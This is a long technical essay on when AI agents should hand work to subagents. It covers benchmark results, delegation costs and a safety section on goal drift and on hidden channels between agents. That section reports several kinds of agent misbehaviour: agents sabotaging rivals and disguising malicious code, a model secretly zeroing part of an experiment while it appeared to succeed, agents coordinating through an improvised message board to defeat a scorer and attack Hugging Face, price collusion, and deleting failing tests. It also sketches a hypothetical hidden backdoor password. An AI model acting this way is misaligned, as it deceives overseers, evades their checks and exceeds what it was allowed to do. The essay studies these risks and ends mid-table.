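To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one subagent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two subagents used up part of the budget and contributed nothing. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one subagent could read company filings while another followed regulation and news and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none of them needed the others' findings until the end.

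Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out test cases. But the threshold rests on an effect that is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. Single agents also scored about 35% on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet an orchestrator helped greatly on one and hurt on the other, so a low single-agent score leaves room for improvement but doesn't show that delegation will help.

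The budgets were also very small by current standards, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A team of agents sharing so few tokens soon runs out, which may exaggerate the losses.

### Where a task comes apart

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes precise the idea that some tasks divide better than others. The authors draw each step of a task as a point, and add an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one in context. An arrow is a *bridge* if removing it splits the graph into two unconnected parts. They propose dividing a task only at its bridges.

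Splitting a job at a bridge, where a single dependency connects its two parts, provably never increases the total amount of rereading. A single agent carries every earlier step into the second part. A subagent that takes over at the bridge carries only the one result it needs, which the single agent would also have carried, so its context is never longer than the single agent's at the same step. Shared background breaks this condition because every subtask depends on it, so the subtasks are no longer connected by a single dependency. The proof also assumes that all the dependencies are known in advance, whereas a real orchestrator has to guess them as it goes.

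Yuan and colleagues tested three existing multi-agent methods with two models. The methods scored below a single agent in all 12 comparisons on two coding benchmarks, but above it in 9 of 12 on a benchmark of research reports and another of everyday office and personal tasks. The researchers' own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the everyday tasks from 53.6 to 71.8 with slightly less input. On the coding tasks, it scored slightly above the single agent in some cases and slightly below in others.

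The everyday tasks contained 2.8 bridges on average, enough to cut a task into about four parts. Scores peaked with a limit of four agents and fell with a limit of five or six. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered scores.

The type of task doesn't fully determine whether delegation helps. In NL2Repo, one of those coding benchmarks, agents build a whole program from a description. All three existing methods did worse there than a single agent, but in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, subagents raised Codex's share of solved tasks from 35% to 58% and Claude Code's from 58% to 65%, on a sample of only 26 NL2Repo tasks. One orchestrator may find a good way to divide a program that another divides badly.

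### Fewer subagents for companies, a thousand agents for a proof

Anthropic seemed to give conflicting advice about subagents in late 2026. On October 22, it urged companies to fold many of their subagents into the main agent, but eighteen days later it described a run with a thousand agents.

Anthropic's October article covers agents that companies build for customers or staff. It describes firms where every team builds its own subagent, until the system copies the organization chart. One firm had about a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer-facing agent. The firm struggled to keep their tone consistent, and the extra steps made customers wait. In Anthropic's comparisons at several firms, a single agent that loads written instructions as needed often gave better answers, and was often faster and cheaper. The article gives no figures for these comparisons.

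Besides parallel work and overfull contexts, it recommends keeping subagents where a single agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions.

In September, dozens of agents and one researcher wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and roughly 6 billion output tokens. In November, to test teamwork, Martin and colleagues (2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*) had one lead agent and 999 helpers write such a proof again without a researcher directing them. The team finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long.

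This doesn't measure the benefit of a thousand agents, because the model was also newer and the team had more to start from. It began with a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and with 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in September. Martin and colleagues report no run with a smaller team under the same conditions.

The two pieces of advice are compatible because a formal proof and a customer's question divide into subtasks very differently. An agent that uses a lemma needs only its statement, which may be a few lines long, not the thousands of lines that prove it. In Yuan and colleagues' terms, the statement is close to a perfect bridge. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each finished piece, so the lead agent doesn't have to judge whether a helper's report is true. There are also far more lemmas to prove than one context could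 hold.

A customer who wants a refund for a damaged parcel may ask about the order, the delivery and the payment at once. Each reply depends on everything the customer has said so far. No program can confirm that the answer was right and friendly, and the customer is waiting. A company that splits this conversation among subagents by department separates many subtasks that depend on each other.

Briefs and reports weren't enough even for the September proof. In early attempts, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The thousand agents shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. They were more like long-running teammates than subagents that report once and stop.

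### Finding flaws and building a game

Anthropic tested groups of agents on both kinds of work. In the first experiment, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

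The coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but it could search anywhere, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the core directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group's advantage therefore seems to come largely from letting agents choose where to look, although its agents also built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw.

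Adding the independent agents' results to the group's would raise the total number of flaws found from 266 to 275. The group also found 12 of the independent agents' flaws, which is more than half of them, although Anthropic calls the methods complementary because only 12 flaws were found by both.

An agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search. In the game-building experiment from the previous section, by contrast, the agents had to build on one another's code. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes, and the drop was steepest with the older models. Anthropic also tried different instructions, including assigned teams and a chief executive agent that gave out the work, but neither made much difference. The finished games ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling screens. Although a program can test whether code runs,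 none of the agents could reliably tell whether a game was good.

### What the orchestrator has to carry

Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. Cost and speed may therefore be the wrong things to optimize in a long session. Garg reached this view while Claude Code was using four subagents to rework part of a program. Three of them took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved about 12 minutes.

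Then the orchestrator suggested checking on the subagents, and he agreed. The tool it used returned a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second check did the same. A transcript stays in the context for the rest of the session, so the orchestrator rereads it on every turn. If the transcript contains 30,000 tokens and 40 turns are left, that one check adds 1.2 million tokens of reading, more than twice what all five subagents read in the example at the start of this section. It also leaves the orchestrator with a long, cluttered context, which makes models less accurate.

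Two of the subagents were also working on the same part of the program. Their tasks differed, but each first had to learn the same design and testing conventions, which is the same problem as the *d* background turns. Garg concludes that tasks that need the same understanding should stay together, and calls this "cognitive locality". Anthropic's guide for developers similarly recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because it already has the context. In an experiment with separate planning, coding, testing and reviewing agents, Anthropic found that the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

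Garg now tells his orchestrator to start two to four subagents at a time, to consider merging tasks before starting five or more, and never to fetch a transcript just to check progress. He cautions that he didn't measure the cost of each call, and that the claim that fetching transcripts was the most expensive mistake comes from the orchestrator's own assessment. He also set these limits while using Claude Sonnet 5, and other models may need different ones.

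### Models that delegate too much

Current models don't reliably judge when delegation is worthwhile. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* listed starting more subagents than the task needs as one of the behaviors developers may have to correct.

On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, about five per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely delegated. The paper attributes Fable 5's heavy delegation to the model's preference. Fable 5's score in the harness where it delegated this much differed by less than a point from its score in another harness. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of delegation, because the two harnesses may differ in more than their use of subagents.

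Delegating well also requires a strong model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored how reliably models delegated within one company's harness. The top two models scored 0.86 and 0.85, while the fast, cheap models scored between 0.42 and 0.45. A cheap model may therefore work well as a subagent but poorly as an orchestrator.

Requiring delegation can help one strong model and hurt another. In one task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), an agent builds a server that runs AI models and is scored in dollars of income per hour of GPU time. When the researchers required the agent to delegate at least five tasks to subagents, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol had rebuilt the server's engine when working alone, but with subagents it delegated small patches to the existing design and gave the subagents no GPU to test them on. These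 are single runs, but they suggest that requiring delegation can turn an agent away from a large idea that doesn't divide into small tasks.

### A rule for deciding

One agent should do the work unless the answers to these questions favor delegation.

1. Can a short brief include everything the subtask depends on, and can a short report return everything that later steps will need? If not, keep the work together. If the only obstacle is background that the orchestrator already has, use a fork.
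2. Would the subtask fill the orchestrator's context with text it won't need again, or can several subtasks usefully run at once? If neither is true, delegation has little to offer, except for a review that benefits from a reader who hasn't seen the author's reasoning, or for easy work that a cheaper model can do.
3. Can a test, a proof checker or a quick look at the source confirm the result? If checking takes as long as the work itself, the orchestrator saves nothing by delegating unless it can afford a wrong answer.
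4. Which subtasks need the same background? Merge those first. With *k* subtasks of *n* turns left, fresh subagents save tokens only if each needs fewer than about n√k turns of shared background, and fewer still with cached input. Two to four subagents are a sensible start.

Using subagents can help a model on one kind of task and hurt the same model on another, so for a job that will run many times, it is worth running a sample of tasks with and without subagents and comparing the cost per solved task.

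In the shop owner's request for sign-in without a password, finding the code that handles logins is a good subtask to delegate, because it takes a long search but only a short report. Changing the login form and writing its tests should stay with one agent, because both depend on the same decisions. Once the change is finished, a fresh subagent can try to sign in with an expired link, a used link and somebody else's link, and report which work.

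## What a short life does to a subagent's aims

Besides accuracy and cost, there is a safety argument for short-lived subagents:

1. Some aims that nobody assigned form, or grow stronger, through what builds up in an agent's context.
2. A subagent with a fresh context starts without that build-up.
3. Its task ends before a long plan could pay off.
4. So it has less room than a long-running agent to form aims of its own or to pursue them.

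A subagent's short life seems to give it less chance to pick up unintended aims and less reason to pursue long-term ones. Suppose the shop owner's coding agent has spent a day trying to get a set of tests to pass. By evening it treats passing them as the purpose of the job and starts deleting the ones that fail. A new subagent briefed to repair the login form hasn't been through that day. It will also run for only four minutes, so it seems to have nothing to gain by saving customers' passwords in case they become useful next week. This argument doesn't cover the orchestrator, which may still pick up aims over the same day.

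### Bounded tasks, copies of Hugh and episodes

Versions of this argument predate today's language-model agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to the common worry that almost any goal would lead an advanced AI system to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources, because doing so helps with most goals. Drexler argues that this applies only to goals without limits in scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that. For a bounded task, long-term subgoals "would offer no net benefit" and would waste resources, so developers can train a system not to plan for them. LessWrong's *AI Services* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

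A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a system whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. A brief to find every security flaw in a program likewise has no natural end, unlike a brief to spend twenty minutes on the login code.

Drexler also described something close to a fresh context. If a fixed system without memory handles each problem separately and receives only the information relevant to it, its decisions are "history-blind". An important difference from today's subagents is that developers trained the translation system only to translate. A subagent normally runs on the same general-purpose model as its orchestrator, and only the brief and the harness make its task narrow. Drexler did not think that services would rule out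 dangerous agents, and he wrote in his retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, that such agents could emerge "with relative ease" in the world he had described.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a thought experiment in which a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had such a machine. In effect, Hugh can pass subquestions to copies of himself, who can pass smaller ones to further copies. A commenter asked what this could achieve if each copy had only one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. There would be about 1.1 billion copies, doing three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic.

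*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) turned the idea into a training method. An expert splits a question into subquestions, several copies of a model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns from the combined answers.

The copies of Hugh forget everything after a day, but the main reason to hope they are safe is that they are copies of a prudent person. Christiano was unsure whether practical versions would keep reflecting human judgment. In a subagent, the model's weights correspond to Hugh's character.

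The third premise depends on a distinction from *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An episode is roughly the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. A model with beyond-episode goals also cares about what happens later, and might behave well during training to gain power afterwards. The safety argument works best if a subagent cares about nothing beyond its own task.

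### Experiments on goal drift

In the best-known test of whether an agent's aims change as its context grows, Arike, Donoway and colleagues made a model the portfolio manager of a simulated investment firm (*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). The system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each simulated quarter, the agent could buy and sell stocks, some better for keeping emissions low and others for making a profit.

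In one version, the agent first had to pursue profits temporarily, then recognize when that phase was complete and return to cutting emissions. All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 quarters, when its context held over 90,000 tokens. Its purchases never drifted in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

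Arike and colleagues then tested whether the length of the temporary phase alone caused the drift. They replaced the phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, and nearly all the drift scores fell sharply. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's own outputs with random text, drift rose with the number of replaced outputs. They attribute this to the model imitating the pattern of its earlier behavior, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' addition task copied their own mistakes. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

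The agent in this experiment drifted towards seeking profits, which its earlier instructions had told it to do. The result therefore shows that an agent can keep pursuing an assigned aim after the aim has served its purpose, not that it can form a new one.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found something closer to an unassigned aim. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and put a rule in the project's instruction file. In one test, the rule was to rely on a stored login check for speed, while comments in the code favored checking again each time for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. It drifted much less when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed.

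Saebo and colleagues infer that training had given the model a stronger preference for security than for speed, and that repeated arguments brought this preference out. The drift was more clearly harmful in another test, where Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy and exported personal data without anonymizing it. The effect also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the speed rule, and Grok broke it in only one run.

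Saebo and colleagues used the same agent for all 12 tasks, so they didn't test the safety argument directly. A direct test would have an orchestrator give each task to a fresh subagent. Every subagent would then be on its first task, when GPT-5 mini still followed the rule. The number of persuasive comments also grew with the context, so they couldn't separate the effect of more arguments from that of more steps.

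Newer models drift less in the original investment task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the task with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using news articles and stakeholder messages that encouraged them to depart from the assigned goal. Over 30 quarters, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift, which left almost nothing for a fresh context to prevent.

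In another of their tests, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without step-by-step reasoning kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Sonnet 4.5 usually did so when it reasoned first. A fresh context would probably have helped the models that failed to switch, because it would have contained the new instruction but no record of the old behavior.

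The contents of an agent's context seem to matter more than how long the agent has been running. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely took harmful actions on ordinary tasks, but the same models, with unchanged weights, did so much more often when their context already contained a record of unsafe work.

An agent's current circumstances may matter too. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Nobody had told the agents to deceive one another, but 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, meaning that they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high after the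 sender had received a misaligned email from the other agent, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. These are only correlations, but if they reflect causes, earlier misaligned emails would not affect a fresh instance unless it reread them, while a stock shortage still would.

A long run can also weaken an agent's original instructions. According to a survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), compaction can silently erase safety constraints, because a summary written to help with the task may omit a rule that hasn't come up again. Reminding an agent of its instructions may not be an adequate substitute for a fresh context. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models played repeated three-player games in which each could gain by exploiting the others, and their behavior became more antisocial over time. Repeating the system prompt often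 made this worse. This result may not apply to most subagents, because they have no rival to exploit.

### What a new subagent still receives

The second premise is true of the orchestrator's conversation, because the harness leaves it out of the subagent's context. But some material builds up outside that conversation. The persuasive comments in Saebo and colleagues' experiment were in the code, so a fresh subagent would read any in the files it opened. A subagent may also have a directory of notes from earlier runs. Menon and colleagues found that several models that had resisted pressure on their own began to drift when they continued a transcript from a model that had already drifted, so a careless handoff could pass the drift to a fresh subagent.

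A subagent also builds up its own context. GPT-5 mini went from following a rule to breaking it every time within nine tasks, and a subagent in AOrchestra could take up to 50 steps. A short life protects against drift only if the subagent finishes before drift sets in, and that time varies greatly between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have run for much longer than GPT-4o mini before a restart made any difference.

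Every new subagent has the aims that are in the model's weights. Anthropic gives a possible example from tests of models doing AI research. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced part of it with zeros while letting the run appear successful. The objection presumably came from the model's training, since sabotage wasn't part of the assigned work. A fresh context can remove circumstances that bring out such a tendency, as it might have done for GPT-5 mini's preference for security, but it can't remove the tendency. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that came from prompts, so their results don't settle how stable aims in the weights are.

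### Aims that arrive in the brief

The brief can also give a subagent an aim that conflicts with the purpose of the whole job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In a multi-agent system, this can happen when an agent puts its own role first. A common case is a verifier (an agent that checks other agents' answers) that rejects answers that are good enough. It acts as if its goal were to approve only answers that are beyond doubt, when the user wanted a correct answer in a reasonable time.

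This failure can happen without a long context. A subagent with the brief "reject anything that might be wrong" could behave this way from its first step, because it lacks the original request, from which it would know when to stop. The search subagent in Willison's example didn't need to know why it was looking for a function, but a subagent that changes things may need to know the purpose of its job to recognize when following the brief would defeat that purpose.

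Unclear wording can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini seemed to drift when its prompt didn't explicitly require it to use its entire budget, including the money already in stocks. When the requirement was explicit, the model consistently followed the goal. Part of what looks like an agent's own aim may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

Narrowing a subagent's brief makes it less likely to plan beyond its task but more likely to cause harm unknowingly. For example, a subagent that hasn't been told about the company's finances is unlikely to form a plan about them, but it also can't tell when its work is about to harm them. Anthropic makes the same point with the example of an agent told to buy new shoes. Anyone would understand that request to include limits on size, price and delivery time, but an agent that takes it literally may ignore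 all of them.

### Caring about what happens afterwards

The third premise is that a subagent's task ends before a long plan could succeed. A short life rules out some plans. A subagent that stops after four minutes can't spend weeks gaining a user's trust, or check later whether a deception worked and try something else.

But some aims need only one action. A subagent that wanted permanent access to the shop's accounts could add a hidden master password in a single edit. The password would keep working after the subagent had stopped, and a later instance with the same aim could use it. Drexler's argument explains why a subagent that wants only to finish its brief has no reason to do this, but it doesn't show that a subagent wants nothing else.

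Training a model in short episodes doesn't guarantee that it will learn short-term goals. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn that goal, or it could learn to maximize gold coins over all time. Both goals might earn the same reward in training, because nothing that happens after the ten minutes affects the reward. Evolution is a loose precedent, since it has run for only a few billion years, yet some people try to influence what will happen a trillion years from now.

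Carlsmith also warns that what developers call an episode may not match the period over which training rewards an agent. He describes a game in which, each day, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some simple agents learned to take the point. Others, trained with Q-learning, learned to give points away almost 90% of the time, even though the method ignored rewards from future days. An agent whose episode lasts one day can therefore still learn to benefit its successor.

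The same could happen with subagents. Suppose a developer trains an orchestrator and its subagents together and rewards all of them when the finished program works. Each subagent's reward then depends on what the orchestrator does with its report, so its episode in Carlsmith's sense is the whole job rather than its own few minutes. This usefully encourages reports that help later steps, but it also trains subagents to act for the sake of what happens after they stop. Carlsmith thinks that the length of training episodes, and whether developers deliberately train for long tasks, affect how likely a model is to develop beyond-episode goals. Both are features of training, so they stay the same however long an instance later runs in a product.

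A fresh context therefore affects the three horizons very differently.

| Horizon | What sets it | What a fresh context does |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or hours of work | The task and the harness's limits | Nothing by itself |
| How far back the agent's information reaches | The context, and any files or notes it can open | Cuts out the orchestrator's conversation |
| How far ahead the outcomes it steers towards lie | The weights, the brief and sometimes the earlier context | Removes only aims that came from the earlier context |

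### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic tested what happens when narrow orders conflict. Three instances of the same Claude model each had to move one Python program on a shared machine to another programming language. Each had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for and stopped rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

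Nobody had assigned the aim of shutting the other agents out. It formed within hours as a means to an ordinary task. This is a problem for the safety argument, because Drexler expected a bounded task to make subgoals like protecting one's work and disabling rivals pointless. He was writing about long-term subgoals, though, and locking out a rival helps within minutes. The task was also less bounded than it looked, because the program, unlike a translated sentence, stays in Rust only as long as nobody changes it back. Asking a subagent to find something and report it is much closer to Drexler's example than asking it to put a shared system into a certain state.

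The experiment is weaker evidence about short-lived subagents. Its agents had no orchestrator, and a sensible orchestrator wouldn't give three subagents incompatible orders, although two people's orchestrators working on the same system might. Four hours is also long enough for each agent's context to fill with signs of hostility, so the sabotage may have grown partly through the build-up described in the first premise. That would be a reason to give agents shorter lives. Anthropic used the same four-hour limit throughout and doesn't report whether the agents knew about it, so the results can't show how an agent's lifespan affects its behavior.

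With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. All the runs had the same conflict in their orders and the same time limit, so the difference must come from the models themselves. A model's weights can hold restraint as well as unwanted aims, and both return with every new instance.

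Some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview reached a truce only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several others, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders.

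Agents needed time to reach a truce because they had to discover that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't simply hostile, and then agree on what to do. In many of the runs that ended well, they also removed their malicious code, apologized and asked for a human to step in. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. If the harness had stopped every agent after twenty minutes, the conflict would have had less time to escalate, but some agents might have stopped before the cleanup and left their sabotage scripts running.

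A better test would compare agents that run for the full four hours with agents that the harness replaces with fresh instances every twenty minutes, giving both groups the same contradictory orders. Each replacement would have no memory of the earlier conflict, but it would find a program in the wrong language and perhaps a script that kept shutting down its work.

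## How separate subagents still share information and act alike

A fresh context cuts a subagent off from other instances only if nothing else connects them. Designers build some connections on purpose, such as a folder of notes that every code reviewer can read. Agents sometimes discover connections that nobody planned. Instances of the same model also tend to make the same choices without exchanging information, because they have the same weights.

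### Connections that designers build in

Suppose the shop's developer gives the code reviewer a memory folder, and the first reviewer writes in it that a user's name is never empty. A month later, a fresh reviewer starts with that note in its system prompt and doesn't check what happens when the name is empty. It has picked up the kind of assumption that a fresh context is supposed to remove.

In Claude Code, a developer turns memory on for one kind of subagent at a time. According to Anthropic, every subagent of that kind then starts with up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file in its memory folder. The recommended setting stores this folder with the project so that colleagues can share the notes. A mistake in a reviewing subagent's notes can therefore reach other people's subagents too. Turning memory on also gives the subagent tools for writing and editing files, which a developer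 may not expect in a reviewer that should only read.

Memory is one of several built-in connections:

| Connection | What a subagent receives through it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming | Its own earlier run | Start a new subagent instead |
| Memory folder | Notes from earlier subagents of the same kind | Leave memory off |
| Fork | The orchestrator's conversation | Turn forks off |
| Messages | Text from other agents in the session | Take the messaging tool away from subagents |
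| Project instruction files | The same standing rules as the orchestrator | Set the subagent to start without them |
| Shared files | Other agents' edits, comments and scripts | Give the subagent its own copy of the code |

A subagent's definition can request a separate copy of the code, and Claude Code then blocks commands that would reach the main copy. But in an interactive session with agent teams turned on, a subagent becomes a teammate if the orchestrator gives it a name. It then works in the main copy, even if its definition requests a separate one, unless the orchestrator also asks for a separate copy when delegating.

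Subagents with separate copies of the code can still share databases, mailboxes or running programs. If three subagents test the shop's sign-in emails with one test mailbox, one might open a link meant for another and report a fault that doesn't exist. Giving each its own mailbox would prevent this.

Some jobs would be impossible if subagents couldn't share any information. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem needed their shared database to avoid duplicating work. Even without a database, an orchestrator passes information between subagents whenever it puts one subagent's findings into another's brief.

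### A message board nobody planned

Agents can also connect with each other through a service built for another purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the largest documented case, an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. METR evaluates AI systems independently of their developers. Its investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning.

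OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact. However, they all installed software from one internal package store, which didn't keep its users apart. An agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folders' names, so it created a folder with a request for help as its name.

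Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Information on the board remained available after the agent that had found it was gone. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then began assigning work to others, and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Several agents acted as orchestrators, although nobody had given the group one. When a technical fault reset an agent to an earlier state, its messages stayed on the board, and agents apparently began to store backups of their notes there.

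Most of the agents that joined the attack wanted to find out how the benchmark scored them. A model labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed per agent:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 25 were following another agent's assignment.
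- 21 wanted to help their peers.

METR didn't check these labels in detail. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting the flaw, but after reading the ExploitGym paper they believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject strings obtained that way. Hundreds of agents put days of work into defeating this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up. They did so mainly to achieve their assigned goal of passing, and the sabotage among the agents with contradictory orders was similarly a means to an assigned goal.

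No agent was assigned to help the others, though, and some did so to their own detriment. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it wouldn't see the result after it stopped but that helping its peers was altruistic. This counts against the argument that short-lived agents have no reason to care about what happens later. In these cases, agents near the end of their runs had less to lose by helping agents that would continue.

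The agents also monitored one another poorly. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to take part or limited what they did. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert.

These subagents were unusual. Many ran for days, and their impossible tasks gave them a strong reason to look for another way to pass. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the main model was unreleased and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The report calls the main model highly persistent. A subagent that searches code for four minutes is much less likely to start a message board, but it could still find an existing one, and newcomers to this board often began posting almost immediately.

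OpenAI replaced the shared store on July 6, which erased the messages on an earlier board, but by the end of July 8 agents had set up two new boards in separate places. The founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. Agents had also used such boards during training since May, so the habit may have been in their weights. METR didn't investigate where the habit came from.

Closing this kind of connection requires finding every place where one instance can write and another can read, then separating those places or making them read-only. A shared cache can also leak information without anyone writing a message, as agents using this cache could see which files others had fetched. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* treats communication between agents as a potential risk, but not as harmful in itself. The planned remedies include tighter network and access controls, confined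 execution and more monitoring.

### The same choice without a message

Agents on the board often understood messages that seemed too terse for an outsider to follow. METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks. In effect, they shared some context before they exchanged any messages.

Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents show how strong such similarities can be, though its documentation does not cover them. In an early version of the game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose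 either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

In another experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct messaging, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. They could see those prices on a public listings board, so this is a weaker example than the branch name of agents acting alike without a connection. Matching prices also don't prove collusion, although Anthropic describes the behavior that way. Prices also match in the textbook version of this game, because competing sellers undercut each other until all of them charge what the goods cost.

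Similar choices do the most damage when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they all set up programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Cutting off communication would have made this worse, because the agents needed a way to take turns.

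Fresh contexts may make subagents act more alike. Agents that run on the same model and harness differ only in their contexts, so new subagents with nearly identical briefs differ very little. An orchestrator can prevent simple collisions by putting a different branch name in each brief. It's harder to stop subagents from making the same mistake, because the orchestrator would have to anticipate it.

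### When three checkers miss the same fault

Suppose the orchestrator has three fresh subagents check the login code, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they always miss the same faults, all three miss 10%, and the second and third subagents find nothing that the first didn't.

Copies of one model usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the model never detects 5% of the faults and misses each of the others about 5.3% of the time, by chance. One checker still misses 10% overall, but additional checkers can catch only the faults it missed by chance.

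| How the checkers fail | One checker misses | All three miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
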